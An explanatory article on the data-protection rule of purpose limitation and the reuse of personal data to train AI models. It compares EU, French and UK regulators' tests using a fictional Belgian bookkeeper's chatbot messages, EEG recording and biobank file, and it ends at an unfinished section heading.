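# Purpose limitation and the reuse of personal data to train AI models

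## Purpose limitation, secondary use and how AI models are trained

Purpose limitation is a rule of data protection law that requires anyone who collects personal data (any information about an identifiable person) to decide on a purpose at the start. They may not later use the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. For example, a clinic that takes a phone number to confirm appointments may not pass it to an insurer looking for customers. Any use beyond the original purpose is a secondary use. Training artificial intelligence (AI) models has become a common one, since people rarely write forum posts, have brain scans or fill in health questionnaires for model training.

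The best-known version of the rule is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since 2018. Article 5(1)(b) sets two requirements. The first, purpose specification, allows personal data to be collected only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". The second, compatible use, bars further processing "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". Further processing for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics counts as compatible if the safeguards in Article 89(1) are in place. "Processing" covers almost anything done with data, including storing them, copying them and training a model on them.

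The fullest official reading of these words is *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), which predates the GDPR. It comes from the Article 29 Working Party, the EU's advisory body on data protection until the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced it in 2018. Under the opinion, a purpose is specified if it is definite enough to show which uses fall within it, and explicit if it is not hidden. A legitimate purpose must comply with the law in general, including the law against discrimination. Other duties also depend on the purpose, because without one nobody can work out which data are necessary or how long to keep them. The Working Party wanted the rule to stop "mission creep", but it also saw value in using data for new ends, and it read the ban on incompatible use as allowing new uses that are close enough to the original purpose.

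### Where the rule came from

In 1972 the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare set up a committee to study how computers were affecting the records that governments and businesses kept on people. After hearing more than 100 witnesses, the committee concluded in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973) that record-keeping systems were gaining power over people faster than people could influence the systems. It proposed five principles of fair information practice, to be enforced through criminal penalties and civil remedies. One would let people stop an organisation that had obtained information for one purpose from using it for another without their consent.

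The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) loosened this rule in its 1980 privacy guidelines. The OECD (2013) kept their basic principles when it revised the rest. Under the guidelines, organisations must specify their purposes by the time they collect the data. Later uses must serve those purposes or others "not incompatible" with them, and organisations must specify each new purpose. Any other use requires the person's consent or the authority of law.

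A few months later the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, put a similar rule into a treaty. The *Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981), known as Convention 108 and opened for signature that January, requires that data be "stored for specified and legitimate purposes" and bars uses incompatible with those purposes. The *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) adds that nobody should be allowed to store data "for undefined purposes". The drafters were thinking of data banks, but the phrase comes close to describing a training set for a model whose uses nobody has yet chosen.

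The EU's 1995 data protection directive adopted the Convention's wording and added the word "explicit" and the provision on research and statistics. The GDPR kept all of this. The United Kingdom retained the regulation after leaving the EU and has since amended it. The UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* now makes clear that purpose specification applies to data collected "whether from the data subject or otherwise", which matters for developers who gather data from websites.

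The 1973 HEW principle let the individual decide on a new use, whereas the European wording of 1995 lets the organisation holding the data judge whether a new use is compatible. A regulator or court may later disagree. National practice then diverged, so what counts as compatible was uncertain well before modern AI. By 2013, as the Article 29 Working Party recorded, Belgium sometimes considered what people could reasonably expect, Germany and the Netherlands balanced interests, and Britain and Greece treated the question as part of general fairness and lawfulness.

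### Controllers, lawful bases and special categories

The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The duties above fall on the controller, even if it hires a contractor to do the work. Training can involve several controllers in turn. For example, a hospital may be the controller for a patient's treatment record, and a company that obtains a copy and decides to train a model on it becomes the controller for the training.

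Every use of personal data also needs a lawful basis, one of six grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR, such as consent, performing a contract with the person or carrying out a public task. AI developers often rely on legitimate interests, which permits a use without consent if it is necessary for a real interest that the individual's rights do not override. A lawful basis does not replace a proper purpose. The Article 29 Working Party treated them as separate requirements that must both be met, and held that a controller could not make an incompatible use lawful simply by finding a new legal ground for it.

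Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the use of special category data, which include health data, genetic data and some biometric data, unless an additional condition applies, such as explicit consent. This stricter treatment goes back to Convention 108. The Council of Europe explained in 1981 that the convention's drafters thought the danger usually depended on the context in which data were used, but that a few kinds of data were likely to cause harm in themselves. The drafters defined health data broadly, to include past, present and future health, both physical and mental.

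EU lawmakers are rewriting parts of this scheme in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position would add an article to the GDPR confirming that developers may rely on legitimate interests to build and operate AI. Many already do so on disputed legal ground, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German report on the text. The member states would leave the definition of personal data unchanged, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). An earlier Council working paper also proposed changing Article 5(1)(b) so that scientific research would count as compatible with the original purpose without a further test. None of this is law yet. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle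 its position in February 2027, after which the Parliament and the Council must negotiate. If purpose and lawful basis remain separate requirements, the new article on AI would by itself address only lawful basis.

### How a model is trained

The kind of AI model discussed here consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the program that uses them. Training adjusts the weights until the model does something useful.

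1. Collection. The developer gathers examples: web pages, books, photographs, users' conversations, medical recordings. Staff or software then clean the material, remove duplicates and sometimes attach labels, such as a diagnosis. Names, faces, opinions and illnesses come in with everything else.
2. Pretraining. For a language model, the training program takes a passage of text, has the model predict the next word, compares the prediction with the real word and shifts the weights slightly so that the real word becomes more likely. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. Models of images or brain signals often learn by filling in parts that the program has hidden. Personal data in the collection shape the weights at this stage, and a model sometimes retains particular passages in recoverable form, which researchers call memorisation.
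3. Fine-tuning. The developer trains the model further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set, to make it follow instructions or to fit it to a narrower task. Here the data can be more personal than in pretraining. They may be real users' conversations, or scans from one hospital's patients. The developer also holds some data back to test the result.
4. Release. The developer offers the model as a service or publishes the weights for others to download and adapt. People then type their own data into it, and if the developer keeps those exchanges, they can become material for the next round of collection.

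In *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, Funta and Kohlenz (2026) argue that lawyers should stop treating "machine learning" as one operation, because preparing data, training, validating, testing and applying a model may each change the purpose for which the data is used. In one of their retail examples, a shop that takes an address to deliver a parcel and later uses the same address to train a recommendation system has changed the purpose. CNIL, the French data protection authority, likewise treats building a training set as processing that needs its own purpose, and assesses development and later operation separately.

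Specifying the purpose of training is manageable when a model has one intended use. CNIL gives the example of an organisation that photographs trains with passengers aboard to train software that measures crowding at stations. The organisation knows the operational use before it takes any photographs, so the purpose of training follows from that use. In CNIL's contrasting example, an organisation compiles images of people, vehicles and food, trains a classifier and publishes it for anyone to reuse. One company might build on it to count people on station platforms, and another to spot defects on a production line. The organisation that compiled the images did not choose these uses and could not have listed every possible use in advance.

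That second model resembles a smaller version of today's general-purpose models, which developers train on broad data and others then adapt to uses that nobody fixed in advance. Purpose limitation compares the purpose for which data were collected with the purpose for which they are reused. For a general-purpose model, the purpose of reuse is largely undefined at the time of training, and the range of possible uses grows as the model becomes more capable. The controller can still describe the kind of model and what it is expected to do, but how much detail the law requires is contested.

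Well before general-purpose AI models became common, a 2016 paper by Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins predicted that purpose limitation "will have to be abandoned". Biega and Finck (2021) quote this prediction in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* and disagree with it. They point to experiments on search, recommendation and image recognition in which additional data improved performance less and less, and argue that many systems could use much less personal data. In their view, the real obstacles are vague guidance, weak enforcement and the difficulty of removing someone's data from a model after training. Their argument for using less data works well for a recommendation system, where engineers can measure when more data stop helping. It is weaker for a general-purpose model, because there is no single task to measure against and data that add nothing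 to one ability may improve another.

### Three traditions

Data protection law is only one of the sets of rules that may apply to a developer. It grew out of the fear that organisations would assemble scattered facts about a person in data banks and act on them without that person's knowledge. It therefore requires organisations to state their purposes for using personal data, limits reuse, and gives people the right to see and correct their records.

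Research ethics began with rules for experiments on people's bodies. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, written in response to experiments that Nazi doctors had carried out on prisoners, made voluntary consent the first condition of research on people. In the United States, the modern system of ethics committees and consent forms owes much to the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. The press exposed the study in 1972, while a committee at HEW, the federal department that included the Public Health Service, was drafting the principles of fair information practice. Consent forms were meant to stop researchers from using people without their knowledge, and they suit studies that researchers can describe beforehand. When researchers began storing blood and records for studies not yet conceived, they had to adapt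 the forms, most often by asking for broad consent, which covers a described area of future research without naming each study.

Neural data laws are the newest of the three. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and in 2024 Colorado became the first US state to cover neural data in its general privacy law. Lawmakers were worried about companies selling headsets that read brain signals outside hospitals, where medical confidentiality doesn't apply, and about what those companies might infer about a person's mental state. They were thinking more about a device and its maker than about training a general-purpose model on recordings pooled from many places.

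### One person, three records

Ilse Maes is a fictional 44-year-old bookkeeper in Ghent, Belgium. She may have epilepsy, and that information appears in three records.

The first record is her conversations with a chatbot. For months she asked it about spreadsheets and awkward letters. Then she blacked out twice at work and began asking about seizures, whether she could still drive, and what she had to tell her employer. The company behind the chatbot collected these messages to answer them, and now wants to fine-tune its next model on them. Most of the text is ordinary personal data, but some concerns her health, and no form or label separates the two.

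Ilse's hospital in Ghent holds the second, a forty-minute electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A neurologist ordered it to find out whether she had epilepsy. She agreed to it as part of her care, and nobody mentioned research. A company is now collecting EEGs from many hospitals to pretrain a brain foundation model, a general-purpose model for brain recordings. The company expects the model to detect seizures and classify stages of sleep, but cannot rule out that a customer will later adapt it to estimate attention or mood. The GDPR governs Ilse's recording. The American neural data statutes would be relevant if, for example, she had lived in Colorado and made a similar recording at home with a consumer headset.

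The third is a file in a biobank, a store of biological samples and linked health information kept for research. Ilse gave blood there ten years ago, answered a long questionnaire, and signed a broad consent form for future health research approved by an ethics committee. The biobank has since sequenced her genome, and it updates her file from her medical records, which is how the suspected epilepsy got there. A developer has applied to train a disease-prediction model on her file and those of several hundred thousand other donors. The form she signed doesn't mention AI or commercial products.

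## How specific a training purpose must be

Before the chatbot company fine-tunes a model on Ilse's messages, it has to say what the training is for. "Training a general-purpose AI model" would be an honest answer, but it may not be a specified purpose within the meaning of Article 5(1)(b). The argument that it cannot be one is short:

1. A purpose must be definite enough for someone to test later uses against it.
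2. When a developer trains a general-purpose model, the model's uses are still open.
3. The developer therefore cannot state a definite purpose for the training.

If this is right, training such a model on personal data would breach the GDPR no matter how the privacy notice was worded or how careful the developer was.

The Article 29 Working Party's test supports the demand for a definite purpose. The controller must settle the purpose by the time it collects the data, and the purpose must show which uses fall within it. The Working Party listed "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" as descriptions that usually fail without more detail. How much detail is enough depends on the setting. A boutique that posts a paper catalogue to its 200 customers need say little more than that it does so. A large online retailer that uses complex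 analytics to personalise its offers must explain how it processes the data and disclose the criteria it uses to profile customers. A company that trains AI models on its users' conversations is much closer to the retailer. The description must make the limits of the purpose clear but need not list every use, and the Working Party thought that long, legalistic descriptions could be counterproductive.

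A general-purpose model's uses are only partly open when it is trained. In its *Generative AI second call for evidence*, published in February 2024, the UK data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), noted that one language model might help people brainstorm, answer a company's customer emails, draft contracts, or do all of these in a single application. Its developer could not have named every customer or task, but did choose to train on text, decided which abilities to work on, and presumably had some plan for making money. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* likewise says that even where a developer cannot yet determine the purpose of deployment, "some context for that deployment should already be clear".

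Another problem with the argument is that purpose limitation governs uses of personal data, while the uses that remain open are uses of the model. A law firm that drafts a contract with a finished model doesn't access the developer's training set, so it isn't using Ilse's data unless the model has retained her messages in recoverable form. On this view, the training purpose only has to specify what the developer may do with her messages. For example, the developer may fine-tune a chatbot on them but not sell them to an insurer.

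That refutes the argument as stated, but the model's uses still matter. Training can harm people through what the model later does, and the EDPB considers a model's intended uses central to identifying those risks. If a developer reveals nothing about those uses, nobody outside the company can judge whether the training is justified.

### What the regulators ask for

In paragraph 64 of its opinion, the EDPB tells national authorities to first identify the activity they are examining, because the stages of developing and deploying a model may be one activity or several, sometimes under different controllers. Some developers can determine the purpose of deployment early. If a developer cannot, the authority should ask what the developer does know about deployment and how that informs the purpose of development. Authorities should expect "a certain degree of detail", which may include the type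 of model, its expected functionalities and any other known context, such as whether the model is for internal use or sale, and whether it is mainly for research or commerce. The EDPB offers these items as examples, so a statement that lacks one does not automatically fail, but paragraph 64 gives no sample of a statement that would pass.

CNIL is stricter and more concrete. For a general-purpose model, it requires the stated purpose to name the type of system and its technically feasible functionalities and capabilities, which means the controller must list the capabilities it can reasonably foresee during development. CNIL accepts as purposes the development of a large language model that can answer questions, generate text, translate, summarise, correct and classify text, and analyse sentiment, and the development of a voice recognition model that can identify a speaker and the speaker's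 language, age and gender. It rejects "development of a generative AI model", which names no capabilities, and "development and improvement of an AI system", which names neither the capabilities nor the type of system.

CNIL also rejects "development of a model to identify a person's age" because it doesn't specify the type of model. This is odd, since the public can learn far more about what the model will do to people from the age statement than from the approved language-model statement, which covers most of what anyone can do with text. CNIL's approved examples also end in "etc.", so their lists don't set the boundary they should.

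CNIL recommends, but does not require, that developers also state the foreseeable capabilities that carry the most risk, the functions that the design rules out, and the known conditions of use. These details limit the purpose more tightly. A developer could state, for example, that a vision system is too slow for real-time detection, or that an image classifier has no categories for emotions. An outsider can check either statement against the finished product.

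The ICO treats developing a generative model and developing an application based on it as different purposes, even where one company does both. It treats building up a store of scraped web data as another purpose, which may come earlier. Why and how the data are used must be clear to the developer, the people whose data go into training, the people whose data the application later processes, and the ICO itself. A developer that states only "developing a generative AI model" will have trouble explaining which processing this covers or why it needs particular kinds of personal data. The ICO accepts that purposes are harder to define early on, but still expects developers to consider what types of deployment the model could lead to and what it will be able to do.

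Separating the purposes answers part of the original argument, because whoever builds a contract-drafting application has their own purpose, which the developer need not have foreseen. It helps Ilse less, because she will learn of that purpose long after her messages were used to train the model, if she learns of it at all.

The ICO kept this position after consulting on it. Its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) reports that respondents of every kind asked for examples of a sufficiently specific training purpose, and says the ICO would consider the request for its next guidance. Neither of the ICO's 2024 papers gives sample wordings like CNIL's. The ICO's general guidance, *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, tells organisations to be clear about their purposes from the start, record them and include them in their privacy information. The ICO updated this guidance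 on 23 March 2026, as the law firm A&O Shearman reported in *New and updated UK guidance on recognised legitimate interest*. A code of practice on AI was still in development in May 2026, according to the ICO (2026).

### When the end use is undecided

The EDPB opened its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) to public consultation in July 2026. On purpose limitation, the draft only restates the rule and refers readers back to the 2024 opinion.

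The draft's guidance on legitimate interests does cover models whose use is undecided. The EDPB distinguishes a purpose from an interest, which is the broader stake or benefit that someone has in the processing. If a developer has not yet decided the precise use of a general-purpose model, the EDPB recommends that it state the objective behind the model's development, in particular whether that objective is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation.

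A developer must still state a more specific purpose than "a commercial model for outside customers". That phrase explains why the company wants a model but gives neither its type nor its functions, so it would fail CNIL's test and supply only a small part of the detail in paragraph 64. It may not describe the interest well enough either, since the EDPB also requires an interest to be "clearly and precisely articulated". The same draft tells developers to define precise collection criteria before they scrape and to collect only the personal data necessary for the purpose, and the word "commercial" doesn't help an engineer choose which websites to leave out.

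### Four statements of purpose

Suppose the chatbot company drafts four versions of the purpose it will give Ilse:

- **Statement A:** "Improving our services."
- **Statement B:** "Developing AI."
- **Statement C:** "Developing a large language model that can answer questions, write, summarise and translate text, and write computer code."
- **Statement D:** "Fine-tuning the large language model behind our chatbot on users' conversations, so that it answers questions and drafts and summarises text more accurately. We will offer the model to the public through the chatbot and sell access to businesses. The model may be able to infer health conditions from what people write. We will not use the conversations to build profiles of individual users."

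No authority has ruled on these exact words. The grades below apply the authorities' published tests to them.

| Statement | Article 29 Working Party | EDPB | CNIL | ICO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Improving our services | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| B. Developing AI | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| C. Model type and abilities | Doubtful | Doubtful: no deployment context | Passes | Doubtful: no likely deployments |
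| D. Type, abilities, deployment and limits | Probably passes | Probably passes | Passes | Probably passes for the training alone |

"Improving our services" is nearly the same as "improving users' experience", which the Working Party rejected, and it does not indicate that the company will train a model. "Developing AI" does, but it is vaguer than both the wording CNIL rejected and the wording the ICO thought too broad to explain.

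The authorities differ on statement C. It has the two elements that CNIL requires and closely resembles the example CNIL approved. An authority following paragraph 64 would probably ask for more, because the company already knows whether it will sell the model and the statement omits this. The ICO would want to know what kinds of deployment the company has in mind. Under the Working Party's test, the statement sets a boundary, since training a face recognition system on the same messages would fall outside it. But the Working Party asked for more detail where the processing is large and complex, and statement C is a single sentence about a model with many uses.

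Statement D adds the deployment, a risky ability and a promise about what the company will not do. The promise may be its most useful part, because Ilse or a regulator could catch the company breaking it. Under the ICO's approach, the company would still have to define a separate purpose for the chatbot. The statement must also be true. The Article 29 Working Party expected authorities to judge whether data are necessary and relevant by the controller's actual purpose, which may differ from the stated one. Even a specific and truthful purpose does not by itself make the training lawful. The company collected the messages to answer them, so it must still show that training is a compatible use.

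### The case for a flexible reading

Many developers want authorities to read the requirement loosely. The ICO received 46 responses to its proposals on purpose limitation, and 12 of the 16 respondents who used its survey form agreed with its overall analysis. Generative AI developers and some law firms told the ICO that it is hard to be explicit about purpose during development because later uses are open-ended. Financial firms that build on other companies' models feared that fixing purposes at the development stage would limit how they could use those models and block beneficial uses. Trade bodies raised the risk of revealing product plans to competitors. Technology trade bodies added that development and deployment run in a cycle, particularly when a model keeps learning, so a rigid line between them could hold back innovation.

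The financial firms' fear partly confuses the two kinds of use. A developer's stated purpose limits what the developer does with training data. A bank can still choose its own lawful purpose unless a contract or licence restricts it. On trade secrets, the ICO pointed out that a meaningful explanation of processing need not include source code or proprietary algorithms, and nothing in statement D would help a competitor much.

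The point about cycles is stronger. If a company uses a chatbot's conversations to train the next version of its model, it is collecting training data during deployment and has to specify the training purpose while people are already using the product. But such a company knows its product, its users and the faults it wants to fix. Most respondents thought fine-tuning was more likely than initial training to meet the requirement, because its purpose is more specific and it involves less data.

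Critics reply that a purpose broad enough to cover any use does not limit how the data is used. Many respondents, including civil society groups and the creative industries, told the ICO that "developing a model" was too broad unless the developer also made the model's uses clear. Some in civil society went further, arguing that nobody could define a specific purpose at the time of training. They agree with developers that a model's later uses are undetermined at that stage, but if they are right that this rules out a specific purpose, the training is unlawful and the rule does not need loosening.

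In other settings, the Article 29 Working Party had allowed a controller to put related operations under one overall purpose. Handling a claim for a social benefit, for example, includes verifying the claimant's identity, checking eligibility and consulting other agencies' records. It warned controllers against using one broad purpose to justify processing only remotely related to the original one. The steps in a benefit claim are related because they all serve the same decision about the same person, whereas translating a letter, writing software and sorting job applications may be related only in that the same model does them.

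A statement that CNIL would approve does restrict what the developer may do with the data. A company that collected text to develop a language model could not sell the collection to advertisers or use it to build files on individuals, because neither use fits the stated purpose. The statement does much less to limit how much data the company collects. Almost any text might help a model that answers questions, and a forum post about seizures is as relevant as a recipe. The critics are therefore largely right about collection but wrong about reuse. A developer could narrow the collection by listing abilities it does not want the model to have, such as diagnosing illness, and leaving out the sources that mainly support them.

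### Abilities the developer did not predict

A test based on a list of abilities is hard to apply when a model develops one that nobody expected. In *AI system development* (2026), the French authority CNIL rejects the objection that requiring a purpose is incompatible with training models that may develop unanticipated characteristics. It says the requirement must adapt to AI "without, however, disappearing". Its solution is to limit the list to abilities that a controller can reasonably foresee. If a model later develops an ability that no reasonable developer would have predicted, the statement of purpose was still specific enough when the developer made it.

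The company pretraining the brain foundation model on Ilse's EEG already knows that a customer might adapt it to estimate mood, so leaving that ability off the list would be hard to defend. CNIL recommends that developers consider the risks of known or reasonably possible deployments, even where a different controller would be responsible for them. If a researcher found a year after release that the model could also estimate a person's risk of developing dementia from an ordinary recording, an ability nobody had predicted, the original statement would have been adequate but would no longer describe what Ilse's recording helped to make.

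What the law requires next depends on what people do with the discovery:

- **A hospital runs the model on new patients.** The hospital is processing its own patients' data and needs its own purpose.
- **The company returns to the old recordings to train a better dementia predictor.** It now knows about the ability, so it must specify the new purpose and check that it is compatible with the one for which the recordings were collected.
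- **The company goes on selling the model as before.** It may be making no further use of Ilse's recording, in which case purpose limitation has nothing to apply to, although the model now does something she was never told about.

An unexpected ability can also affect the people in the training set directly. The EDPB warns in its 2026 draft that a model could infer more about individuals by combining their training data with data about other people. It adds that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a model after training, so someone who objects to the new ability may have no simple way to withdraw their data.

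The standard of reasonable foresight will be harder to apply as models become more capable. A developer whose earlier models had unexpected abilities can foresee that the next one will have unlisted abilities, but not which ones. Adding "and other abilities" to the statement would be accurate but make it vague again. The standard could also encourage developers to test less, since a company that does not look for risky abilities can more easily claim that it did not expect them. Authorities could prevent this by treating foresight as reasonable only if the developer had tested earlier or smaller versions of the model.

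Testing the finished model helps less, because by then developers have already collected the data and trained on them. CNIL suggests that they use the results of testing and validation to specify more exactly what a system cannot do, but the Working Party wanted the purpose settled no later than collection. A developer can satisfy both by publishing a list before it collects anything and revising it after testing. The revised list would reach people before the next round of training, but too late for those whose data trained the model in which testing revealed the new ability.

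## When data collected for one purpose may be reused for training

Besides having a specific purpose, the chatbot company must establish whether training on Ilse's messages is compatible with its original purpose for collecting them, which was to answer them, and whether it has a lawful basis for the training. These two questions are easy to confuse. A regulator judges compatibility by comparing the new use with the old one, and lawful basis by examining whether the new use is justified in its own right.

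A use can pass one test, such as having a lawful basis, and fail the other, being compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. An online pharmacy may have a real commercial interest in predicting what its customers will buy, but they gave it their prescriptions to get medicine, which has little to do with sales forecasts. The chatbot company may have the opposite problem. Training a chatbot to answer better is arguably close to running one, but the company's contract to answer Ilse doesn't give it a lawful basis for training, because it can answer her without training on her data.

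Recital 50, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, has encouraged people to treat compatibility and legal basis as one question. It says that if a new use is compatible, "no legal basis separate from that which allowed the collection" is required. Taken literally, this would let the company use its legal basis for running the chatbot to cover training as well. But the Article 29 Working Party had taken the opposite view in 2013, and a recital cannot override the articles. The literal reading also fits badly with the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models. The Irish data protection authority had asked how a developer could justify training on "first-party data", meaning data it collected from the people themselves. The EDPB answered with the full test for legitimate interests, which would hardly have been necessary if compatibility were enough.

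The company must show compatibility only for secondary use. If its privacy notice already named training as a purpose when Ilse wrote a message, then training was one of the purposes of collection, and the company needs only a sufficiently specific purpose and a lawful basis. If the company added training to its notice in March, it must show compatibility for everything she wrote before then, but not for later messages, whether or not she read the notice.

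### Five factors and one set of messages

Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists what a controller must consider when it wants to use data for a new purpose and has neither the person's consent nor a specific law to rely on:

1. any link between the old purpose and the new one;
2. the context of collection, in particular the relationship between the person and the controller;
3. the nature of the data, in particular whether they include special category data;
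4. the possible consequences for the person;
5. safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes).

The list is open-ended and gives no factor a fixed weight. It grew out of the Article 29 Working Party's 2013 opinion.

The Court of Justice of the EU applied these factors in 2022 in a case about Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider. After a technical fault, Digi had copied customers' data into a test database. It failed to delete the database, and a hacker later accessed it. The Court required a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the original purpose and the new one, and required that the new use not depart from customers' legitimate expectations. It found such a link between testing for errors and providing the service, because errors could harm the service customers had paid for. But keeping the copy after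 the tests ended was a breach.

The chatbot company can rely on that ruling if it uses Ilse's messages to correct a fault in the chatbot she uses, such as a habit of misreading spreadsheet formulas. But it also wants to train its next model and sell access to businesses, so her messages would help build products for other customers. This use is still linked to the original purpose, since a better model would also answer her better, but the link is much weaker than in Digi's case.

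The context counts against the company because Ilse was asking for help in what looked like a private conversation, not contributing to a product. The nature of the data counts against it more heavily because she described blackouts and asked about seizures.

Training probably has no consequences for most users. A single message among millions shifts the weights very slightly, and nobody learns anything about its author. But the model may memorise an unusual passage and repeat it to someone else, who in Ilse's case could be her employer. People who know about the training may also stop asking chatbots about their health.

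The last factor is safeguards, over which the company has most control. The Article 29 Working Party accepted that good safeguards could partly make up for weaknesses elsewhere. In an annex on big data, it said that making predictions or decisions about particular people almost always needed consent, while looking for general patterns could be compatible with the original purpose if the organisation kept the analysis strictly apart from its dealings with individuals. Fine-tuning is closer to looking for general patterns. Pseudonymisation protects people less in conversations than in database records. If the company deletes Ilse's name, the text may still describe a bookkeeper in Ghent who blacked out twice at work.

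Together, the factors make a reasonable case for training on her spreadsheet questions, provided the company told her beforehand, let her refuse and removed identifying details. They make a poor case for training on her questions about seizures. The company would need software to find and remove the health messages, and the software would miss some.

### If the data were collected on consent

Suppose that Ilse had instead ticked a box allowing the company to store her messages to continue earlier conversations. Article 6(4) does not expressly exclude data first collected on consent, so a company could argue that the five factors still apply. The EDPB wrote in 2024 that the article supplies criteria "for certain legal bases", without naming them. In its earlier guidelines on connected vehicles, however, it ruled out the compatibility test for later uses of data that a carmaker collects from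 a vehicle with the consent required by EU rules on electronic communications. The carmaker must ask for consent again or point to a specific law.

The reasoning applies well to training. People consent to a particular purpose, and their consent would mean little if the company could decide for itself to widen it. A company that asked once can also ask again. Training a new model is a much bigger step than a closely related use such as a security test, where requiring new consent every time would arguably annoy people and protect nobody.

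Under the stricter reading, Ilse is better protected if the company originally asked her permission than if it relied on a contract or its own interests. As a side effect, a company that may want to reuse her data later has a reason not to ask. If it does seek new consent, a switch it has already set to "on" does not count. The Court of Justice held in 2019, in a case about the online lottery company Planet49, that a pre-ticked box is not consent.

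### A gap in the European guidance

None of the EDPB's AI guidance applies the five factors to a case like Ilse's. In paragraph 17 of its 2024 opinion, the EDPB lists the compatibility of purposes among the subjects it does not analyse. It adds that Article 6(4) "may be relevant" to AI models and that national authorities should assess whether that article applies. The Irish authority had not asked about compatibility when it requested the opinion. The EDPB's July 2026 consultation draft on web scraping covers only data from sources outside the organisation (paragraph 5), and its one paragraph on purpose limitation, paragraph 23, does not discuss the five factors.

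The gap covers the years of messages, searches, photographs and documents that a technology company collected to run a service, which may be its most valuable training data. National authorities have only the text of Article 6(4), the Digi ruling and a 2013 opinion to work from. CNIL does tell developers to run the compatibility test before training on data they collected for another purpose, and it explains the factors, but its guidance does not bind the Irish authority, which supervises many of the largest American technology companies in Europe.

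### The legitimate interests test

The guidance covers lawful basis in far more detail. A developer can rely on legitimate interests only if it passes all three steps of the test.

The company must first have a legitimate interest, which the EDPB defines as one that is lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and real rather than speculative. This requirement is usually easy to meet. The EDPB's own examples of such an interest include developing a conversational agent to assist users.

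The training must also be necessary for that interest. The EDPB wants authorities to consider whether a model trained without personal data would serve the same purpose, whether the volume of data is proportionate, and whether a less intrusive method would work as well. What counts as less intrusive depends partly on whether the company deals with the people directly. The EDPB cites a 2024 judgment about the Dutch tennis association, which had sold its members' details to sponsors. The Court of Justice observed that the association could have asked its members first. A company that scrapes forums cannot ask millions of strangers, but the chatbot company can ask Ilse on screen. Developers usually answer that too few people would say yes and that those who did would be unrepresentative. That may be true, but a company could test it by asking a sample of its users.

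The last step is to weigh the company's interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned. The EDPB's factors include the sensitivity of the data, the scale of the processing, whether children are involved, how likely harm is, and any benefits to the people themselves. The EDPB also cites a 2023 judgment against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In that case, the Court of Justice did not rule out "product improvement" as a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of Meta's processing and that users could not reasonably expect it.

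If the balancing test goes against the company, safeguards beyond those the law already requires may change the result. The EDPB suggests replacing real names with invented ones, waiting a reasonable time between collecting data and using them so that people have time to act, and offering an unconditional opt-out before training starts. The opt-out goes beyond the ordinary right to object, under which a person must give grounds relating to their own situation and the company may refuse if it has compelling reasons.

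Passing all three steps would not be enough in Ilse's case, because legitimate interests cannot justify the use of health data. In the same 2023 judgment, the court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, the ban on special category data covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies.

The EDPB's 2026 draft offers scrapers a narrow way around this, based on a ruling on search engines. The collection of sensitive data must be incidental, and the activity must resemble a search engine's in relevant ways. The developer must be unable to tell beforehand what it will collect, and it must take serious steps to keep sensitive data out, delete what it finds and stop the model from revealing the rest. The draft does not cover data from a company's own users. Even if it did, the chatbot company would struggle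 to meet the third condition, because it knows that people ask chatbots about their health.

### What people can reasonably expect

People's reasonable expectations matter in both tests. They are part of the context of collection under Article 6(4), and the EDPB gives them a key role in the balancing step. The EDPB says that a company cannot assume people expected the training just because it met every duty to inform them, for example through its privacy policy. Authorities should also consider whether the data were public, the relationship between the person and the company, what the service is for, which privacy settings it offers and how else the model might be used.

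Whether people can reasonably expect their scraped data to be used for training depends mostly on the website it came from. In one EDPB example, a person uploads material to a freely accessible platform that does not prohibit scraping and warns its users that it may happen. That person can reasonably expect developers to train on the material. In another, users cannot reasonably expect this because the platform blocks automated collection and states that it does not allow AI training on their data. Two further examples apply the full balancing test. A company fails the test if it gathers public voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator without adding protection for the recordings or against misuse. A developer of a text model generally passes if it uses only what people have manifestly made public, limits memorisation and harmful outputs, respects copyright objections, names its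 sources and helps people exercise their rights.

With first-party data, the company deals with Ilse directly, so it can tell her about training clearly and at the right moment. If it does, she is more likely to expect it. But the direct relationship also counts against the company, because she gave it the messages for a particular service and never made them public. The EDPB distinguishes between using someone's input to tailor the service to that person and using it to change the service for everybody. Ilse would be much more likely to expect the first.

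Expectations are a problematic legal standard because companies can change them. The EDPB notes in its draft that recent generative AI developments may have made people aware that others collect and reuse what they post. If awareness counted as expectation, every large scraping operation would make the next one easier to defend. The EDPB resists this conclusion by adding that people do not always expect such use in all situations and for all types of data, but it does not explain how an authority should distinguish resigned awareness from a reasonable expectation.

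### Meta's public posts

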